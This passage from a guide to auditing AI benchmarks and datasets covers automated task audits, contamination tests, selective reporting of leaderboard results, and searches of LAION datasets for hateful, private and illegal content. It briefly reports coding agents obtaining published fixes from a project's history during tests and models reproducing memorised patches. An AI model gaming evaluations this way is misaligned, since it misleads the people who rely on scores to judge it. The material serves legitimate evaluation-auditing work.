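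Of the passing attempts, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of these tests. Counting them as failures reduces the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The exact figure depends on AI judgements about what an instruction implies, and some of the missed cases are obscure. One submission went wrong only when a program assigned a list to itself in reverse order. Still, the result suggests that faulty tests inflate scores as well as lower them, so a corrected score won't necessarily be higher.

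### Auto Benchmark Audit

Five engineers per task is too expensive for most benchmarks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, therefore built Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), in which AI agents do the first review. It works like this:

1. The user supplies the benchmark's name and the web address of its data or code.
2. An AI agent called the evidence collector downloads the materials and works out what counts as a single task. It then writes and runs a script that records every task in the same format, with the instruction, the reference answer and the locations of the tests and environment files.
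3. An auditor agent opens the files for one task and checks them against a rubric. In the main study this was Claude Opus 4.7.
4. For each fault, the auditor agent records whether it lies in the instruction, environment or evaluation, how severe it is, which files contain the evidence, why it matters and how to fix it.

In static mode, the auditor agent reads only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads logs of agents' earlier attempts and the results of their tests, which can expose problems that appear only when the software runs.

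The severity scale relies on a thought experiment. The auditor imagines giving the instruction, without the tests, to five experienced developers in the field and asks whether most of them would produce a solution that passes:

- 0 means that the instruction is clear enough and the tests are fair.
- 1 is a minor fault. A competent developer could work out what the tests require, but only with deliberate effort, and some would choose another reasonable interpretation.
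- 2 is a major fault. Expertise can't make up for what the instruction leaves out, or the tests check something else.

The scale measures ambiguity, not difficulty, so a very hard task with a clear instruction gets 0. A vague instruction also gets 0 if every developer in the field would interpret it the same way. The dose calculator task would probably get 2, because it doesn't specify which rounding rule to use.

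Wang and colleagues ran ABA in static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

| Domain | Tasks | Major fault | Minor fault only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
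| Images and other media | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |

The 42.2% rate for safety benchmarks is worrying, because a faulty benchmark could make a dangerous model look safe. About half of the faults in these benchmarks were in the evaluation, which Wang and colleagues attribute to complicated grading by AI judges and rubrics. But the rate counts ABA's flags, some of which may be mistaken. ABA flagged 488 of the 516 tasks in three of the 22 safety benchmarks, and without those three the rate is about 34%. Such uniform results may come from a single fault in a grader shared by many tasks, or from a benchmark that doesn't fit ABA's format.

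Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings from static mode and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. These findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of them a safety benchmark, so ABA's accuracy on safety tasks is unknown.

The best evidence for ABA comes from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Its maintainers had proposed changes to 22 of the tasks without seeing ABA's results. Wang and colleagues identified 21 faults behind those changes that could mislead an agent. In trajectory mode, ABA had found 14 of them (67%), or 17 (81%) counting partial matches. One task asked the agent to let other programs control the keyboard of a simulated computer, but the test checked for the connection only at a file location that wasn't in the instruction. ABA also reported 11 faults in seven tasks that the maintainers hadn't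 changed, and human reviewers fully agreed with eight.

Comparison with OpenAI's audits suggests that static mode misses many major faults. Static mode flagged major faults in 21 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, while OpenAI's engineers confirmed about 82 in the difficult subset alone. On SWE-Bench Pro, it flagged 85, compared with OpenAI's 200 to 249. ABA's definition of a major fault may be stricter, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Across eight benchmarks, the share of tasks found to have major faults was 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode than in static mode.

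A static audit costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. At that price it is worth doing first, as long as nobody assumes the unflagged tasks are sound.

### BenchGuard

Tu and colleagues take a simpler approach with BenchGuard. They give a model the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings in one prompt, rather than letting an agent explore the files. The model works out what the task requires, checks each part against the others, and then merges duplicate findings. It classifies faults into 14 types, such as a wrong numerical tolerance or a missing software package.

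BenchGuard's two rules for counting faults are useful in any audit. Two findings count as one fault if a single repair would resolve both. A finding counts as two faults if someone could repair part of it and leave the rest.

Tu and colleagues used BenchGuard to find 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators then confirmed them. Fifty bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench provided a fairer test because experts had independently revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 separate faults. The best single model identified 13 of the faults exactly (54%), and five models together found 20 (83%). The five-model audit cost under $15, but it produced 383 findings, including duplicates, for people to sort through.

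The experts also missed problems. One reference solution dropped two samples from the data, though the instruction didn't mention dropping any. All five models detected this, but the expert revisions had not addressed it.

Wang and colleagues compared the two tools, running both with Claude Opus 4.6. ABA found 15 of the 24 faults in BIXBench and BenchGuard found 13, and each found 10 of the 12 in ScienceAgentBench. A difference of two faults is too small to show that either tool is better. BenchGuard is probably more convenient when all of a task's files fit into one prompt. ABA is the safer choice for tasks built on a large software project, such as those in SWE-bench, because Wang and colleagues have tried it on them, whereas Tu and colleagues leave such benchmarks to future work.

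### An order of checks for one task

An auditor with a single task to examine can combine these methods, starting with the cheapest:

1. Record the versions of the instruction, environment and tests. Then run the tests on the reference solution, which should pass, and on the unchanged code, which should fail. Repeat both runs a few times, because a test that fails at random will also fail good agents at random.
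2. Read the instruction before looking at the tests or the reference solution. List what a solution must do and any point on which competent programmers could reasonably differ.
3. Open the environment as the agent would find it. Check that it contains the tools, files and network access that the instruction assumes, and that it doesn't contain the answer.
4. Match each thing the tests check with a requirement on the list. A check without a requirement may fail good solutions, and a requirement without a check may let incomplete ones pass.
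5. Confirm each suspicion by running code. Write a solution that follows the instruction but differs from the reference solution on the disputed point, and see whether it fails. Then write an incomplete solution and see whether it passes.
6. Read several attempts by strong agents, including some that passed.
7. Ask a second reviewer whether the alternative solution from step 5 was reasonable, and record the fault together with the code that demonstrates it.

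For the dose calculator, the auditor would find the missing rounding rule in step 2, then in step 5 submit a version that displays 11.2 ml. Its failure would give the auditor a demonstration that anyone could repeat.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit that made step 5 compulsory. The audit used two AI systems to check 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. The systems flagged 1,091 tasks as having tests that rejected a valid solution, although for 128 of these only one system did so. Running the code proves that the tests reject a particular solution, but someone still has to decide whether that solution was reasonable, so step 7 is necessary.

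Step 6 is worth the time even after you have read the files carefully. When Dan and colleagues reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, an audit of agents' failed attempts flagged 39 tasks that an audit of the files had missed. Some faults appeared only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.

Dan and colleagues also have a good rule for repairing tasks. If a hidden test checks a behaviour that the reference solution adds, the instruction must mention the behaviour, but not how the reference solution achieves it. They didn't rewrite tests to fit an instruction, and they generally discarded tasks with faulty tests. After each change to an instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. For the dose calculator, the makers could add "to the nearest 0.1 ml, rounding ties up" to the instruction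 and give the task to a programmer new to it. If that programmer's calculator displays 11.3 ml and passes, the makers can put the task back in the benchmark under a new version number.

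## Detecting contamination and selective reporting

A task with a clear instruction and fair tests can still produce a misleading score. If the answer was in the model's training data, a pass may reflect memory rather than skill. If the developer tried many versions of the model and published only the best result, the score is partly luck. Auditors can't detect either problem by reading the task, so they need evidence about the model's training and the results the developer left out.

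### Searching the training data

There are several tests for contamination, and most of them work without the training data. None can prove that a model is clean.

| Test | Access needed | What a clean result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Search for exact or near copies | The training data | Paraphrases, translations, and data the auditor didn't search |
| Canary string (a unique marker in the benchmark's files) | The model or its training data | Copies of the questions without the marker |
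| Newly written parallel test | The model | Exposure that made no difference to the score |
| Date split (questions from before and after the training cut-off) | The model, its cut-off date and dated questions | The same, plus later training on newer data |
| Memory probe | The model, sometimes with its word probabilities | Memories that the probe failed to draw out |

The most direct test for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. This takes minutes for a dataset as small as WardTalk. Commercial training collections are far larger, so developers search them automatically for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a training collection in 36 languages, describes the usual steps. Software puts the test questions into a standard format and lists every run of 8 to 13 words or fragments. It then processes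 each training document the same way and removes any matching content.

Suppose item 117 begins "A doctor prescribes paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram for a child weighing 18 kg". This sentence has 15 words, so it contains three sequences of 13 consecutive words, all of which include "paracetamol". If a forum post copies the question but uses the American name, acetaminophen, a search for 13-word matches finds nothing. A search for eight-word matches would find four, but shorter searches also pick up more stock phrases that don't indicate contamination.

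Paraphrased test items are harder to find than exact copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training texts that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. Most of the test items had at least one, and standard methods for removing benchmark material caught few of these duplicates. The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only the 100 closest matches for each item.

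The auditor should search the training data as it stood after filtering, because filtering can make leaked questions more common. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed benchmark questions into web text and ran several filters that developers use to select high-quality documents. One widely used filter ranked the questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a leaked question about 20 times as common in the training data.

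A match doesn't prove that contamination changed the score, so the auditor should recalculate the score without the matching items. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did this when comparing a new way of selecting training data with random selection. The new method led by 2.05 percentage points with the 163 matching items included and by 2.10 without them, so those items did not explain its lead.

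### Canary strings

A canary string in a benchmark's files lets cooperative developers find them and exclude them from training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on a file that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, has one in every task, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). Reuel and colleagues also accept test files encrypted with a public key, which ordinary web crawlers can't read. Compressing the files isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack them automatically.

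*AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same string in its public files and its unpublished questions, then checks whether a model reproduces it. It looks first for an exact copy, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces, and then for near copies with a few changed characters. Separate strings would be better, because a model that reproduces the shared one may have read only the public files.

A clean canary test is very weak evidence that a benchmark hasn't leaked into a model's training data. Anyone who pastes a DoseCheck question into a forum will probably omit the canary string, and a developer who wants to cheat can delete it.

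### New questions and later questions

Researchers at the data company Scale AI tested whether models had memorised GSM8K (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). For the test, people wrote 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers kept these problems private at first. They also held some extra ones in reserve, because testing a commercial model meant sending the questions to its developer's servers.

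The new problems had to be as difficult as the old ones for a lower score to be evidence of memorization. The writers matched the number of steps, and the team discarded problems until the sizes of the answers were similar. When 19 people tried to spot the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

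Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorisation. But even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models of the time showed almost no drop, but they may still have seen GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company removed the benchmark from only that model's training data. They think it's more likely that a strong model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. A parallel test therefore measures how much contamination inflates a score, which is usually what a buyer needs to know, but not whether contamination occurred.

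A date split takes less work because the questions already exist. The pharmacist could compare Model A's results on old nursing exams with its results on exams published after its training cut-off. If the score falls, Model A may have memorized the old exams, or the newer ones may be harder. An older model whose training ended before either set came out can serve as a control. A similar fall in its score would suggest that the newer exams are harder.

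### Memory probes

A memory probe tests whether a model knows details of a test item that it would be unlikely to work out. In TS-Guessing, a probe that *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists among detection methods, the auditor hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. A model that gives the exact wording has probably seen the question.

The pharmacist can already run a simple test for contamination, because Model A matched five of DoseCheck's six wrong answer keys. If those keys contain random typing errors, A is unlikely to have reached the same numbers by calculation. The matches are much weaker evidence of contamination if the keys reflect a common mistake, such as confusing milligrams with millilitres.

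Other probes use the probability a model assigns to each word, since memorised text tends to be more probable. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that these signals can be weak in modern models and that small changes in wording can change the verdict. Later training on human feedback can also erase these signals. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested detection methods on models trained in several stages, and none could reliably identify which part of a benchmark the developer had used. It concludes that records of the training data are the most reliable evidence and that statistical tests should only supplement them.

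Whatever the method, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that auditors record what they looked for, what access they had, how often the detector gives false alarms, and how long the benchmark had been public before the training cut-off. A finding of no contamination applies only to the model tested, because its successor may be trained on newer data.

### OpenAI's probe of three models

OpenAI first noticed contamination on SWE-bench Verified in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required an edit_only parameter that the instruction didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1. Passing such a test is a good reason to suspect contamination, because a model that has memorized the fix can supply the missing requirement.

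OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, tests and reference patch (the programmers' own code change). It had 15 turns to draw out details and could adapt its approach to earlier replies. After each turn, a judge model rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 knew the solution and might have given it away, another judge checked the strong cases for leaks. OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

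GPT-5.2 was given part of an issue's title and reproduced the exact condition that the reference patch added to Django. Gemini was given only a task ID and reproduced another Django patch, including the line numbers. Claude named the right file in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and the code beneath it word for word.

The Claude example is weaker evidence than the other two. The reference patch deleted the lines that Claude quoted, so they came from the old code, which an agent receives with the task. Claude had evidently trained on Astropy's code, but it may not have seen the fix. The two Django examples are strong evidence that the models had seen the solutions, though they may have seen them in the project's public history rather than in a copy of the benchmark. Either way, passing those tasks no longer shows that a model can find the fix on its own. OpenAI doesn't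 report how many tasks produced strong evidence, so readers can't use the probe to correct any model's score.

The same method found rarer and milder contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete patch. But an agent can also find a solution during the test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from a project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. After the firm switched to another test, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Copying can't explain the whole change, because the two tests contain different tasks and many of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were faulty.

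An auditor has to read the agent's log to catch this kind of copying. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes how the firm currently uses software and AI judges to look for attempts that obtained a published solution, which are scored zero. On the command-line tasks, an agent may read a library's documentation, and it may search for the solution as long as it finds nothing.

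### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Even without contamination, a developer can mislead by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors enter a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models, and found that some developers could test many private variants of a model and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

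The researchers entered two identical copies of a model to measure the effect of luck. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, so they had both a stake in the outcome and first-hand experience of the system.

The best score exceeds the average even when all the variants are equally good. If the random errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then:

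expected excess = σ × c(n)

Here c(n) is the average highest value in n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The identical copies had margins of error of about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, σ is 21 ÷ 1.96, or about 11 points. For DoseCheck, we assume σ is one percentage point, or two items.

| Variants tested | c(n) | Excess on the Arena (σ = 11) | Excess on DoseCheck (σ = 1) |
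|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 0.6 percentage points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 1.2 percentage points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 1.5 percentage points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 2.0 percentage points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 2.2 percentage points |

If Model A's developer had tried 27 equally good variants on DoseCheck and published the best score, luck alone could account for A's two-point lead over Model B.

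The leaderboard's operators dispute how much this matters. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It adds that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and open to every developer, and that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than the expected noise.

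The figure of 11 points is compatible with the table. It implies a σ of about 5 points (11 ÷ 2.25). Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, collecting five times as many votes would reduce σ from 11 to about 5. The simulation by Singh and colleagues is less convincing. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another, and LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores arbitrarily.

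The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also points out that variants can differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be real. This is a fair point, and new votes on the chosen model would show how much of the lead is real and how much is luck. LMArena promised to label scores "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It would be simpler to apply the rule to every developer and publish the number of variants.

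Fresh votes still don't reveal the withheld scores. Responding to an earlier reply from the Arena, the software developer Simon Willison argued that those scores would help people judge how well a company builds models.

Private testing also gives developers more visitor prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% increased its win rate against a fixed rival from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena replies that this experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, not the live leaderboard. The experiment is still good evidence that a developer can improve results on Arena-style prompts without improving the model generally.

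An auditor should also check that all the scores come from the same model. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

### Which benchmarks developers highlight

Developers also choose which benchmarks to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark named in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were named by only one developer and 38.5% for only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models.

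This makes models hard to compare, and it gives chance another way to affect the reported results. If two equally good models were tested on 20 benchmarks, each would lead on about ten by chance, and either developer could truthfully announce those wins.

The study can't show that developers hid bad results. It covers announcements, not the longer technical documents that often accompany them, and a company may omit a benchmark because it is faulty or too easy. Baack and colleagues found that criticism had little visible effect on a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025, reviewers reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report.

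The auditor can compare an announcement with the developer's previous one and ask about any benchmark that has disappeared. Better still, the auditor can request a list, with dates, of every benchmark and model variant the developer tested before release. An incomplete list is hard to detect from outside, but by providing one the developer makes a specific claim that a former employee or a later inspection could contradict.

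### FrontierMath's funding and access

Developers can also withhold information about the benchmark itself. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that its contract had prevented Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, from saying so earlier. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

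Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and it has the solutions to all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with its contributors.

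Access creates an opportunity to train on the answers, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did so. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they argue that such a deal invalidates the very idea of evaluation. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the held-back problems.

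Those 50 problems are a sensible safeguard, but a score of 25% on them has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so the comparison could reveal only a large advantage. Epoch AI still discloses OpenAI's funding and access on the page for the corrected benchmark. Anyone who quotes an OpenAI score on FrontierMath should repeat that disclosure and say who ran the test.

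## Examining datasets for representational harm, private data and illegal content

Demeaning captions, scanned passports and photographs of crimes are harder to find than leaked benchmark questions, because they vary too much for auditors to search for known text, and the datasets are enormous. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion entries, according to LAION, the nonprofit that compiled it. Looking at each image for one second would take 185 years. Auditors therefore search mostly with software and check a small part of the results themselves.

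### The procedure

1. Define the harm so that two reviewers would usually agree on a case, and decide what counts as one case.
2. Draw a random sample from the dataset in the form that users download.
3. Scan the sample, or the whole dataset if possible, with keyword lists, classifiers or hash lists. A classifier estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, so a matching hash can identify a known image without anyone opening it.
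4. Check the flagged items by hand, along with some unflagged ones.
5. Compare groups, for example by measuring whether captions about nuns are sexual more often than captions about monks.
6. Report the result with its uncertainty, the tools' known weaknesses and the number of items that wouldn't open.

Auditors first need to define the content they are looking for. Representational harm means depicting a group in a way that demeans, stereotypes or erases it, which is different from denying the group a resource such as a loan. People disagree about where representational harm begins. The law partly defines private data and illegal images, but the definitions vary by country.

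*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) is a good model for this step. It sorts the contents of many datasets into six categories, each with a written definition. The self-harm category, for example, covers content that encourages or normalises self-harm or gives instructions for it. Each dataset's original labels are listed beside the study's categories, which shows that one dataset's "mental health" label fits the self-harm category only partly. The study also counts a dataset once even if it appears under two languages.

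### What zero hits in 3,000 items means

Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 random items by hand and finds no identity documents. If a share p of the dataset consists of such documents, the chance that a random sample of n items misses them all is:

P(no hits) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If identity documents made up 0.1% of a dataset, a random sample of 3,000 items would have about a 5% chance of containing none. An auditor who finds none in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that they make up less than about one item in 1,000. For a sample of n items with none found, the upper limit at 95% confidence is approximately 3 ÷ n.

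| Random items checked, with no hits | Upper limit (95% confidence) | Cases this allows in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 58 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.8 million |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5,800 |

WardTalk has 12,400 question-and-answer pairs, so if a sample of 3,000 contained no cases, the whole dataset could contain a dozen at most. The same result would give almost no reassurance about LAION-5B, which has billions of items. These limits also assume that the reviewer recognises every case. If a scan catches only 60% of identity documents, the upper limit on their share of the dataset, based on 3,000 items, rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%.

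Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare content. 404 Media reported that a study of LAION-5B found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, or about one in every 1.8 million entries. An auditor would need a random sample of roughly 5.4 million entries for a 95% chance of including at least one. Auditors can instead search where the content is most likely to be. This can prove that the content exists, but they can't apply the hit rate to the rest of the dataset, and finding nothing doesn't put an upper limit on the total.

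### Linking each analysis to a decision

An audit can easily produce dozens of charts that nobody acts on. The template in *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) is meant to prevent this. It gives each analysis a field for its output and another for the action to take. Other fields record the effort required, the tools the analysis depends on, and whether it uses the data directly or a classifier's predictions. For instance, counting pronouns uses the text itself, while estimating the age of people in photographs relies on a model that may be biased.

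The template groups analyses by who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the two are associated. The table gives examples of each.

| Question | Analysis | Possible result | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the data? | Detect names, faces and contact details | Captions give private addresses | Remove the entries or restrict access |
| What is in the data? | Estimate the share of sexual or violent images | Explicit images in a dataset for general use | Filter them, or tag them so that a model can learn to recognise them |
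| How are they associated? | Compare the topics that occur with different identity terms | Words for old age occur mostly with illness | Add other material, and test the finished model for the same bias |

The last row comes from their analysis of C4, the web-text collection. Words for old age occurred there 110,000 times, often near terms such as "dementia". Deleting those passages would be easy, but it would leave even less text about older people. In LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION dataset, several terms for sexual minorities occurred mainly with pornographic topics. Filtering out the sexual content could remove nearly half the instances of some of those terms, so a developer might then need to add other material.

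Díaz and colleagues call these "toy examples" and don't report how accurate their classifiers were. They also don't say how skewed a dataset has to be before someone should act. An auditor can partly solve this by agreeing on a threshold and an action with the dataset's owner before running the analysis. The same result can justify different actions in different cases. Removing items from a benchmark affects every later score, while an outside auditor of a training set may only be able to publish a warning.

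### Tiny Images and ImageNet

In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) started with the labels of Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures sorted under about 76,000 nouns. The nouns came from WordNet, as ImageNet's categories did, and included racist and misogynistic slurs. Auditors can read a list of labels quickly, and they need little further evidence to show harm when a slur is used as the category for someone's photograph. The makers withdrew the dataset. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) explains that checking the images by eye would have been difficult because each was only 32 by 32 pixels.

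ImageNet's makers had already judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive. Prabhu and Birhane therefore examined the pictures in its most popular version, which has 1,000 categories. Using face-detection models, they counted between 101,070 and 132,201 people, none of whom had consented to being in the dataset. The higher figure came from a model with more false positives.

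A nudity classifier then gave each category an average score. Prabhu and Birhane chose five high-scoring categories, all swimwear, underwear or miniskirts, and searched them by hand. They confirmed 62 images as misogynistic, including pornography and voyeuristic photographs taken on beaches or up women's skirts. The classifier helped them decide where to look, but its scores couldn't measure abuse because ordinary swimwear also scores highly. The other 995 categories could contain similar images, so 62 is a minimum.

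Prabhu and Birhane also compared men and women using models that guess gender from appearance, a technique they call scientifically flawed. Their figures on gender are therefore weaker evidence than the images they checked.

The audit itself could have exposed the women in the photographs. The researchers identified some of them, including teachers and doctors, through reverse image search. They chose not to publish further details of those cases, but their public data files describe the images found by hand. It would be safer to give such a list only to the dataset's makers.

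### LAION-400M and the effect of scale

LAION-400M has about 414 million images with captions from the web. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) report in *Multimodal datasets* that typing harmless words such as "Asian" or "aunty" into its search page returned pornographic images. The search engine may have caused some of these results, so they also counted captions directly. Of the 34,516 entries with "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, in the caption, 34.1% had at least one term from a short list of sexual words in the caption or web address. The share for "nun" was 16.4%. LAION's safety flag had rated most of these "Desi" entries as unlikely to be unsafe.

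The searches are good evidence that the dataset contained pornography and that the flag missed some of it. The percentages are rough because the word list included "hot" and "adult", which have innocent uses, and a program that matches parts of words would also find "hot" in "photo". Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a proper filter would need better methods. The counts would also be more informative if compared with the same counts for "monk" or "Swedish".

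Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, asked whether a larger dataset contains a larger share of hateful text. They compared LAION-400M with the more than two billion entries in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They took 100,000 captions from each file in the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. The program pysentimiento scored each caption as hateful, targeted or aggressive, and a caption counted toward the hateful share if any score exceeded 0.5.

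| Dataset | Share of captions flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.298% | 0.292–0.304% |
| LAION-2B-en | 0.344% | 0.341–0.347% |

The headline increase of about 12% is conservative because it compares the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second. The central estimates differ by 15%. In absolute terms, the increase is about one extra caption in every 2,200.

The difference between the datasets is much better established than its cause. LAION had also lowered the minimum similarity between a caption and its image from 0.30 to 0.28, so looser filtering could explain the rise. With only two datasets, nobody can separate that effect from the effect of size. The intervals also cover only sampling error. Pysentimiento gave a hate score of 0.90 to a political headline about government money going to illegal immigrants, and readers would disagree about whether that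 is hate speech. If the larger dataset had more news headlines, that alone could raise its rate.

A confidence interval applies only to the dataset that the auditor sampled, and extrapolating from it to another dataset can be misleading. Applying the upper limit for LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en would have given a maximum of 7.1 million flagged captions, but the direct sample of LAION-2B-en put the number at 7.9 million or more.

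### Illegal images in LAION-5B

For most auditors, searching for child sexual abuse material is illegal even with good intentions. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, found a way to do it without viewing the images. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods:

- The team sent web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse material. These fingerprints still match after small changes to an image.
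- A US child-protection centre supplied exact hashes, which the team compared with those already listed in the dataset. An exact hash stops matching if anyone changes even a small part of the file.
- The team used confirmed matches to find similar entries, and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for images that might not yet be on any list.
- The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally examine such images, checked the results where possible.

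Thiel described the work in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. It began with an outside tip. The first sample produced no matches, so the team turned to entries with more suspicious keywords or safety scores. PhotoDNA accepted only five queries a second by default, and checking the full dataset at that rate would have taken 37 years.

According to 404 Media, outside organisations validated 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected instances. The real total is probably higher. About 30% of the links the team checked were dead, but the images could still be in copies that developers downloaded earlier. Thiel guessed that the dataset contained two to five times as many instances as the study found. He also said that most of the material had an "unsafe" score above 90%. This partly reflects where the team looked, so a developer shouldn't assume that entries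 with low scores are clean.

LAION replied that its datasets contain only links and that it had filtered out illegal content before release. Neither point refutes the finding, because anyone who trains a model has to download the images. Thiel said that checking against child-safety organisations' lists during collection would have removed all the known material.

The team reported the addresses privately because a public record of deleted entries would work as a directory of abuse images. The Decoder reported that LAION later released a version of the dataset with 2,236 links removed. An auditor who finds suspected abuse material should stop, leave the image alone and contact the national reporting body, preferably under a plan that a lawyer has approved in advance. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* confirms that its researchers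 viewed none of the abuse content, which also protected them from psychological harm.

### Personal data in CommonPool

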